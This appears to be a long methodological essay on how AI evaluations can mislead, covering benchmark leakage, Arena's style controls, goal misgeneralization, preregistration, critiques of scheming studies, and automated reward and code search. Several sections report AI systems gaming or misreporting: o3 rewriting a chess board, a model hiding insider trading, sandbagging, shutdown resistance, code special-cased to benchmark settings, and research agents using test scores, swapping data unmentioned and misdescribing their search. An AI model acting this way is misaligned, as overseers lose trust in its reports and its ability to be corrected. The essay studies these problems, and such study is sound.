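The image classifiers had normally not trained on the test images, but language models may have trained on their test questions, as Qwen's ability to complete MATH-500 questions suggested. Developers also differ greatly in how much they prepare their models for particular kinds of test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings disagreed at first, but agreed much better after every model had practised on the task. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt found that rankings were stable in the ImageNet era but are unstable on benchmarks that combine many language tasks.

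Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, repeated the ImageNet experiment with GSM8K. They paid people to write a private set of 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones, so the new set was no harder. Some models' accuracy still fell by up to 8% on the new set. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, as did several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests they had memorised some of those questions.

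However, the leading models of the time lost little or nothing, and even the worst affected could solve new problems: Phi-2 lost 6% but still got more than half of them right. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had also seen GSM8K but could do the arithmetic anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a small gap on easy problems doesn't show that a model's training data were free of test problems.

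More recent evidence is less reassuring. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests four base models, which have had only general training, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a question and checked whether it produced other test questions and answers that were not in its prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers then recalculated the scores, marking every leaked question as wrong.

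| Base model | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but this correction is too harsh for a fair ranking, because the model might have solved many leaked questions without having seen them. On GSM8K, 80.1% of the questions leaked and the score fell from 91.2 to 17.2, so ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. The leak may have added only about five points to the GSM8K score, unless the model also memorised questions it didn't write out. The table shows how much of each score comes from questions the model had seen, which is more than the model would have lost on a fresh test.

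The same researchers reran MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Kimi stayed ahead, though its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5.

The older studies are therefore only partly reassuring. A language model that leads another by a wide margin often still leads on new questions, but the scores can become poor measures of ability, and a high rank may reflect what a developer trained on. The risk is greatest for models that a developer has tuned to a particular leaderboard.

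### Choosing the score itself

A developer who enters the best of 27 variants is choosing a model by a score that someone else has fixed, so new votes or questions can show how much of the model's lead was luck. When a leaderboard's operators change the score after seeing the ranking, new data can't settle whether they were right, because the new score may give the same ranking every month and still measure the wrong thing.

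Arena changed its score in this way in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, began by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". They suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers, and added terms for style to the regression. With length alone, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

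$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_a - \beta_b + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_a - \text{length}_b}{\text{length}_a + \text{length}_b}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the effect of length on votes, which the regression estimates together with the strengths. If $\gamma$ is positive, a model no longer gets credit for wins expected from its longer answers. The full version also controls for headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, tying for first on hard prompts.

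The change made sense because, if voters favour length for its own sake, a developer can climb the leaderboard by making answers longer without making them more useful. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Li and colleagues cite, had already made a similar correction to win rates from an AI judge. But the correction can go too far. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, and the regression can't separate that benefit from padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that analysts have some freedom in choosing which features to control for. They published the old and new rankings side by side, with the data and code, so readers could see what the decision changed. In August 2025, Arena returned to the plain formula for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there.

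The reasons for changing a metric can depend on how models rank. In September 2026, Arena redefined "steerability", one of its scores for AI agents. The old score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user had corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. That is a flaw regardless of which model benefits from fixing it. But Arena also explained that the newest leading models need fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage. Citing the new score as evidence that those models are better would therefore be partly circular.

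Errors in a benchmark's answer checker are easier to judge, because people can examine each case without knowing the ranking. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, which asks AI agents to fix real software bugs. The new tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 agents. The leading agent fell to fifth place, as its success rate dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Repairs can raise or lower scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports pass rates before and after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, revised some of its tasks. On one task the average rate rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken set-up had let the old checker accept wrong answers.

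## Can a finding about a model's goals depend on a measure chosen afterwards?

Just as Arena's operators had to decide what counts as a good answer, researchers who study a model's goals have to decide what goal its designers intended. They sometimes decide this after seeing what the model did, as the chat-model team could if its model turned out curt. Findings of goal misgeneralization, in which a system seems to have learned the wrong goal, therefore depend on who specified the intended goal and when they did so.

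### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that learns to maximise a reward $R$ and then acts in a changed environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent, while still acting capably, now earns little reward because it appears to optimise a different reward, $R'$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random doesn't count, because it has lost its capabilities.

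Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, the researchers moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

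Let $R$ give 10 points for touching the coin and $R'$ give 10 points for reaching the end. During training, the two are always equal:

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau) \quad \text{for every run } \tau \text{ through a training level}$$

More training data of this kind can't show which of the two the agent has learned. The test levels can show that, but not which one the designers wanted.

| What the agent does | If the goal was to get the coin | If the goal was to reach the end |
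|---|---|---|
| Reaches the end of a training level | Success | Success |
| Runs past the coin to the end of a test level | Failure | Success |

In CoinRun, it is hard to rename the goal afterwards, because the game existed before the experiment and its code awards points for the coin wherever the coin is. But a team that wanted an agent to run to the end of the level could have trained it on the same levels and would have reported a success. Designers who know in advance that the difference between these goals matters can include levels in the training data that distinguish them. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test.

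In another of the experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization if the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems". If its designers wanted it to collect yellow things, it did well. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) had described an earlier version with different objects, in which the agent also preferred the right colour to the right shape. They presented it as one of four demonstrations of failure, although they acknowledged that the training reward had no straightforward extension to the new maze.

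The formal definition doesn't settle which goal was intended either. It compares two explanations of a path $\tau$. One is that an agent with some goal produced it, and the other is that a "device" did, meaning a fixed rule for responding to observations:

$$P_{\text{goal}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} w_R\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{rule}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} w_d\,P(\tau \mid d)$$

The first sum averages the probability of the path over all the goals $R$ the agent might have, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand ($w_R$). The second does the same for devices $d$. Goal misgeneralization requires $P_{\text{goal}}$ to be larger than $P_{\text{rule}}$ on average, and the reward to be low. Langosco and colleagues tested this on paths they had generated on a grid. The calculated probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 both for paths to the goal and for paths to the place where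 the goal used to be, and 0.07 for largely random paths. The calculation can therefore detect purposeful movement, but only the low reward separates misgeneralization from success. That reward depends on which square the researchers label as the goal.

Researchers also usually name the behavioural objective after watching the agent. Langosco and colleagues say that, for their purposes, showing that a plausible one exists is enough. They recognised that the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, so they built levels where it could pass through the wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases. They had formed the "move right" hypothesis after seeing earlier results, but they then tested it in a way that could have disproved it.

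The researchers describe another agent's objective more loosely. In a game that rewarded opening chests, this agent went out of its way to collect more keys than it needed. They say its objective was to collect as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", which would fit many kinds of behaviour. A commenter on the post by jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the agent might instead be collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests.

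### Would the labellers have preferred a refusal?

When the reward comes from people's judgements, researchers may not know what reward people would have given in the case that matters. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, a DeepMind paper, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) list this only as a "possible example".

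They speculate that InstructGPT trained mostly on innocuous questions. On those, a model that always gives an informative answer earns the same reward as one that does so only when the answer is harmless, just as an agent in CoinRun earned the same reward whether it was seeking the coin or the end of the level. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The labellers may therefore have preferred the advice on shoplifting, in which case the model did what its reward encouraged. That would be specification gaming, or scoring well on a reward that fails to capture what the designers want.

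*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, by the DeepMind team, suggests that InstructGPT's advice is goal misgeneralization if the labellers would have preferred a polite refusal, and specification gaming if not. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers would have disagreed with one another.

Suppose 55% of the labellers would have preferred a refusal to the model's advice. By majority vote, the advice is then a case of goal misgeneralization. With a slightly different group of labellers, the figure might have been 45%, and the same advice would count as specification gaming. Anyone who wants to classify the advice now already knows what the model said when they choose the labellers, the wording of the refusal and a rule for combining the verdicts.

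The diagnosis affects what developers should do next. Shah and colleagues suggest more varied training data as one remedy for goal misgeneralization, but adding more harmful questions could make things worse if the labellers prefer harmful answers. Developers would then have to change the labelling instructions. Shah and colleagues expect such cases to become harder to classify as systems get more complicated.

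### How much searching did the examples take?

In *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, Kaufmann asked the team whether its results had taken much "coaxing". Rohin Shah, replying from memory and warning that some details were probably wrong, said that two examples had taken none because the team had found them in existing systems. One was InstructGPT. The other was an agent that had learned to follow a partner around a course and kept following when the partner took a wrong route, even though this lost it points.

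The team designed the other examples. In one, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers expected that an agent trained only on short episodes, when monsters are nearly always around, would keep collecting shields after the monsters had gone. At first the agent simply ran away from the monsters, so the team made them faster. In some versions, it also didn't learn to plan its route competently. The team had to adjust the game "quite a bit" before the results were fairly clean.

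A second game was supposed to show the same thing in an agent that never stops learning, but the agent typically didn't learn to collect shields. The team eventually removed the shields and had the agent chop down trees instead. It chopped them so fast that almost none were left to regrow. A third example worked immediately. A language model whose prompt contained only sums with unknown quantities output "What's 6?" when given a sum with no unknowns.

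The team also tried many ideas that it didn't publish. One was that a model that had learned to summarise news might invent facts when summarising essays that contained few. Shah recalls that it sometimes did, but that overall the model seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

This much searching is fine if the claim is only that goal misgeneralization can happen, because one real example is enough to show that, even if a team had to make the monsters faster to get it. The search matters if someone uses the published examples to estimate how often training goes wrong, because the attempts that produced no misgeneralization are missing. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were deliberately designed and so provide little information about how likely the problem is in practice. On their *Goal Misgeneralization* website, they label some videos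 "cherry-picked" and link to randomly selected ones beside them.

Shah and colleagues distinguish odd behaviour from a wrong goal, but the distinction leaves room for judgement. They attribute a goal to a model if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, and they accept that several goals may fit at once. A researcher who considers enough candidate tasks may therefore find one that fits behaviour that at first seemed merely odd.

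### What did evolution select for?

The best-known precedent for goal misgeneralization is human evolution. Langosco and colleagues describe evolution as optimising for genetic fitness, while people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. The usual measure of fitness is inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the genes people pass on through their own children and by helping relatives who carry the same genes. On this view, evolution "trained" humans for fitness but humans use contraception, so training an AI system for one goal may produce a system that pursues another.

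But evolution has no written reward function, so an observer has to supply one. Critics of the analogy argue that inclusive genetic fitness is a label for whichever traits are spreading at the time, rather than what natural selection favours. Most peppered moths in England were once light-coloured. When soot blackened the cities, birds could spot light moths more easily, and dark ones spread. When the air got cleaner, light ones spread again. "Selection for fitness" describes all three periods, although the favoured colour changed twice.

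The critics compare this with a breeder who likes light moths and lets more of them breed. The genes for lightness then have higher fitness by definition, but the breeder is selecting for colour, and fitness only measures how strongly. They argue that natural selection similarly favoured particular human desires, such as the desire to have sex, have children and look after them. Since people still have these desires, the critics conclude that evolution's "training" worked rather well.

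Defenders of the analogy reply that each moth colour spread because it helped moths survive and reproduce, so reproduction describes what nature selects for better than any particular colour does. They also point out that a man could easily have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, and that many men know this but hardly any do it. The critics answer that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so evolution never selected for using them. Others think the comparison should be between populations, since few species have multiplied as successfully as humans.

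| What evolution supposedly selected for | What people do now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As many copies of one's genes as possible | Almost no one tries to maximise these | Failure |
| Particular desires, including the desire for children | Most people still have them | Success |
| Growth of the population | There are billions of humans | Success |

The participants in this dispute can agree about how people behave. Some also agree on a weaker claim, that a drive can stay the same while its effects change with the environment. This justifies some worry about AI systems, even if evolution had no single goal. Human evolution gives much less support to the stronger claim that a trained system's behaviour will probably end up unrecognisably far from its training goal, because the apparent distance depends on which goal the observer names. CoinRun is better evidence than people's use of contraception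 because AI developers at least write their rewards down.

### One experiment, 2,430 versions

Researchers increasingly study language models as psychologists study people, by giving them scenarios and recording what they do. The behaviour they want to measure may be clear, but there are many ways to measure it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom, grouped by the stage of the study.

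| Stage | Choices on the list |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model family, version, randomness settings, computing budget, base or fine-tuned model |
| Environment | Memory, tools, placement of instructions, number and roles of agents, timing of requests |
| Prompt | Wording, examples, length, retrieved documents, order of instructions |
| Design | Tasks, scenarios, samples per condition |
| Responses | Coding rules, treatment of refusals, validity criteria, retries |
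| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, control variables, number of metrics, exclusions |
| Reporting | Leaving out models or prompts, hiding pilot studies, presenting exploration as planned |

Even a routine choice from this list can change a finding. Suppose the team runs a scenario 100 times to test whether its chat model resists being switched off. The model complies 56 times, resists 14 times and refuses to take part 30 times. The rate of resistance is 14% if the team counts the refusals as harmless, 20% if it excludes them and 44% if it counts them as resistance. The team could defend any of these rates, since refusing to take part might be caution or a way of avoiding shutdown.

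To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation of anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number influence a later estimate. Someone who first hears a high figure for the height of a mountain, for instance, will tend to guess higher. She tested nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the initial number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the number and five questions, and analysed the results with and without outliers:

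$$9 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 2{,}430 \text{ specifications}$$

An anchoring index of zero means that the initial number had no effect, and a negative index means that estimates moved away from it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the specifications gave language models scores from strongly negative to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that language models anchor much like people, not at all, or in the opposite direction.

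A researcher could also choose which models to report. Vaccaro points out that finding the effect in three models from different families sounds like a robustness check, but the three may have been selected from a much larger set of results. A researcher who tested nine models could choose from 84 different sets of three.

The width of the range is weaker evidence than it looks. If all 2,430 specifications had the same true value and independent errors, the highest result would still be about 3.5 standard errors too high on average, and the lowest about as far below. Most of the choices also change the experiment itself, and only the treatment of outliers is purely a choice of analysis. The results may therefore differ because some models are more prone to anchoring than others, or because the effect depends on the question. In that case, a result reported for one model and one question is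 accurate, but it would be a mistake to present it as a fact about language models in general. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real.

Researchers can easily search for a version of these experiments that gives a particular result, because running another version on a language model may take seconds and cost a few cents. An experiment on people would need new participants each time. Ordinary benchmarks are also cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are usually fixed, which leaves less room for a search. Vaccaro recommends preregistration because searching is so easy, and a multiverse analysis would at least let readers see all the results.

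### When does a test show scheming?

A claim that a model is scheming, which usually means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, has more serious implications than a claim about anchoring. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that much of the research on scheming was not rigorous enough to support strong claims either way, and compare it to earlier attempts to teach apes language.

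In that earlier research, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers noted down impressive signs like this one without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and analysed the signs statistically. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. The longest "sentence" attributed to Nim had 16 signs and mostly repeated the words for giving, eating and oranges.

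Summerfield and colleagues criticise scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated terms. A study of models playing chess against a strong program illustrates the problem of definition. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as clear evidence of hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a bad move could count as cheating.

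The choice of comparison matters as much. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that this result also fits a more ordinary hypothesis, that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model told to finish a set of problems is also ordered to shut down, and sometimes it keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control with the same structure and a harmless story, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers between the desserts just as often, the shutdown result may only show that models handle conflicting instructions inconsistently.

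Researchers who run such experiments can reasonably defend them as showing that a behaviour is possible. One team told a model to manage an investment portfolio under pressure, and the model traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. The team treated the result as "an existence proof", not as evidence of how often this would happen. A contrived scenario can provide such a proof, just as a redesigned game can for goal misgeneralization. Summerfield and colleagues themselves distinguish what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). Their criticism of the sandbagging study is strong if the claim is about propensity, but the study still shows that a model can selectively hide what it knows, which matters to anyone who relies on its test scores.

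The dessert control also wouldn't make the shutdown result harmless, because a model that overrides a shutdown command out of confusion is still hard to shut down. The explanation matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere and for deciding whether "scheming" is the right word. Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely, and they say their criticisms don't apply to every study. They also note that some researchers had begun to use control conditions and preregister parts of their analyses.

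*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a result can depend on the choice of questions. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions selected for the main results, compared with about 6% on a larger, preregistered set. The effect was therefore present on both sets, though much smaller on the second. The difference needn't be due to luck, because some questions give a model more opportunity to express a harmful view than others. For the same reason, neither percentage can serve as the model's general rate of misalignment.

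## What changes when AI agents run the search?

A person has to set up each reward or analysis they want to try, which limits the number they try. AI agents (language models that write and run code over many steps) can now do this work and search much more widely than a person, and readers may see only the winning result. But researchers can also restart an agent from the same point with no memory of its first attempt, which they can't do with a person.

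### How a language model searches for a reward

Automated reward design uses the same loop as tuning by hand, with a language model in place of the designer. The model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate rewards as short programs. The system checks that the programs run, trains a policy on each reward and scores the policies. It keeps the reward whose policy scored highest, and the model revises that reward for the next round.

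*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka, an early method of this kind, on a task where a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards. After a million training steps on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the model how that reward's components, such as the points for reaching and for pressing, had changed during training. Each reward had only one training run, so luck may have affected the exact order, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between best and worst.

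More rounds of revision don't always help. In one experiment, Eureka generated 16 candidates per task, divided among rounds in different ways. On seven of ten tasks, the division made little difference. On the other three, a single batch of 16 did worst, so feedback from earlier rounds helped.

The search also doesn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward, which the model never sees. The researchers measured the distance between the two for four methods on ten tasks. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. This fits the older finding that the best reward for learning need not resemble the measure of success, and it means that similarity to the benchmark's reward is a poor sign of progress.

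### Do the search methods themselves hold up?

Each new search method involves its own choices, and its inventors usually test it in their own set-up. The same researchers built the BIRD benchmark to compare methods under equal conditions. They ran six published methods on simulated robot tasks, and five of them trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

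The researchers then tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- using the saved policy that scored highest on the candidate reward
- summarising the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work.

If none of the 30 choices had an effect, about one in 40 would still have a 95% interval entirely above zero, so we would expect roughly one positive result by luck. Most of the four positive results are therefore probably real. Many of the other choices came from published methods, but their effects were small or unclear in new settings.

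The researchers also searched for a better method themselves. They started from RDA, which has an AI judge rate images of the robot instead of using the benchmark score. They tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when the last one beat RDA's success rate by 21 percentage points. That gain has a standard error of about 5 points, so even if none of the 24 configurations were better than RDA, the best could appear to lead by up to 10 points by chance. They also used judgement to choose which configurations to build on, and most of the earlier ones had a smaller training budget than the last.

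The results on those four tasks are therefore weak evidence for the size of the improvement. But the researchers also ran the new method on all 21 tasks in the comparison, along with a variant that ranks candidates by the benchmark's own signal. The variant came first and the original second. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded the four development tasks, and when they excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development.

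### High scores and strange behaviour

Leaving out the development tasks tests whether the method scores well elsewhere, but not whether the score measures the right thing. Two of the authors therefore watched 257 clips and rated how fully each robot had completed its task.

| Group of tasks | Correlation between ratings and benchmark score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
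| MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (physical care) | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The nine high-scoring but unnatural humanoid policies mentioned earlier came from HumanoidBench. In an Assistax task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

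The raters didn't know which method had produced a clip, but as authors they knew the purpose of the study. A low correlation between the score and the rating also doesn't show which is wrong. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, partly because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. On HumanoidBench, they were much stricter, because the reward counts upright forward movement that they didn't consider walking.

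An AI judge working from images has similar problems. On poor policies, the study's judge was about as close to the benchmark as the human raters were. On good policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search guided by this judge would therefore get less reliable feedback as its policies improved.

### Programs fitted to the test settings

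A similar loop can improve ordinary programs. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models rewrite programs for a graphics chip to run faster. In each round, the model received its program's speed on a few settings, and a new version replaced the old one only if it scored better on them. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winning version on a setting not used in the search.

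Of 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on the measured settings, 16 (30%) did not keep that gain on the held-out setting. In nine of these, the model had tuned the code for the particular settings it was scored on without being asked to, which Gallego calls benchmark fingerprinting. In one cryptographic task, every measured setting used degree 2, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special branch for that case. The program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings, but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out setting, which used degree 3.

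Two more of the 16 programs gave wrong answers in the new setting, and three used strategies that suited only the measured data or sizes. The last two were real improvements, but the hardware couldn't run them any faster in the new setting. Excluding them, the rate of actual overfitting was 14 in 53, or 26%. Twelve of the 16 ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the original speed, so a user would lose the promised gain but little else.

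Testing on the held-out setting also missed some fingerprinting. Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed that setting, and some models wrote a special branch for it and passed. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the disclosure, and the four branches that depended on the disclosure disappeared without it. On the held-out setting, one model's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it.

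Repeating the measurements wouldn't have revealed the overfitting, because these programs really are faster on the measured settings. They resemble a reward tuned to one learning algorithm. Gallego used a single chip and ran one search per task and model, so the 30% is a rough figure. When he repeated three of the searches, one overfitted program reappeared with a different fingerprint, and one original gain didn't recur.

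### Do AI scientists pick by test score?

Some agents carry out whole studies, from the idea to the written paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both generate several experiments and score them internally to decide which to pursue. Good practice is to make this choice using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end.

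Luo and colleagues took 20 projects from each system and picked five experiments per project, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

| Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
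|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 used them more heavily. The experiment doesn't measure how much this would inflate a published result. With the 10,000 test examples used here, the best of five equally good models would score at most about 0.6 points too high, but with 100 examples it could score up to about 6 points too high.

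Luo and colleagues found no sign that Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2 chose whichever metric looked better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the metrics in the prompt. Both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had generated, and didn't always mention this in their papers. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs, although deliberately wrong labels should have limited it to about 70% or 80%. Both systems ran on models that are now old, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

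### The same estimates, a different conclusion

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two newer agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied using the same data. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in two runs and Codex in three. The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

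| | Neutral prompt | Prompt to seek support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates significantly in favour | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs concluding support | 10% | 90% |
| Codex: estimates significantly in favour | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs concluding support | 15% | 25% |

Claude Code's conclusions reversed between the two prompts while its estimates barely changed, so checking only the estimates would have missed the reversal. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute it mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated what result would count as support, compared with eight under the other prompt. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because by the paper's counts at least six of those eight runs also concluded support, while none of the 11 did.

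The agents were prompted to report selectively, so the experiment shows that an agent may do so when asked, but not that it would do so unasked. A milder prompt, which assigned the agents the belief that immigration strongly reduces support, had little effect on their conclusions.

Agents can also err towards negative results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 for model use to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the papers' authors, but rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. According to Kirgis and colleagues, they then presented "underpowered negative results as substantive findings". Dropping an attractive claim is good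 practice when it fails a test that could have confirmed it, but these tests were too small to confirm the agents' hypotheses.

The original authors firmly rejected both papers, but they knew that agents had written them. Two cases are also too few to show how common the problem is. A repeat of one case with a different model and software had nearly all the same problems.

### Rerunning the agent to correct a p-value

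Gelman and Loken argued that a p-value depends on which tests a researcher would have run on other data. With a person this is usually guesswork, but with an agent it is possible to find out. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, use this idea in a method they call selective replay:

1. The agent receives a prompt and the full data. It chooses an analysis, writes the code for it and reports a p-value, $u$.
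2. The researchers draw many smaller random samples from the data and run the agent's code on each. They sort the samples into favourable ones, where the p-value is $u$ or lower, and the rest.
3. They start a fresh copy of the agent on samples from both groups, with the original prompt and no memory of the first run.
4. Each copy commits to an analysis. It then sees a description of the original one and judges whether the two test the same hypothesis with the same statistical model.
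5. The researchers compare how often the copies chose the original analysis in each group, and use the difference to correct the p-value.

Let $a_1$ be the probability of choosing the original analysis on favourable data, and $a_0$ the probability on the rest. If there is no real effect, a fraction $u$ of all data sets would be favourable. The corrected p-value is the share of favourable data sets among those where the agent chooses this analysis:

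$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

If the agent's choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, $a_1$ equals $a_0$ and the p-value stays at $u$. If the agent chooses the analysis only when the result looks favourable, $a_0$ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to data like those in the immigration study. They asked an agent running GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. It tested six outcomes, chose support for helping the unemployed and reported a p-value of 0.0123. Fresh copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable samples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%). The correction is

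$$\frac{0.0123 \times 0.158}{0.0123 \times 0.158 + 0.9877 \times 0.064} \approx 0.030$$

The finding was still significant, but weaker than the original p-value suggested. In its log, the agent had described its tests of the other outcomes as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The reruns show that its choice did depend on the results, so an agent's own account of its search isn't enough to rule out selection.

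### How well does selective replay work?

To test the method, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The prompt encourages a search, so these rates are weak evidence of how agents behave when given one fixed hypothesis to test. They then applied selective replay to GPT-6-Luna's results, and also tried it on real data with a placebo treatment and on simulated trials with a real effect.

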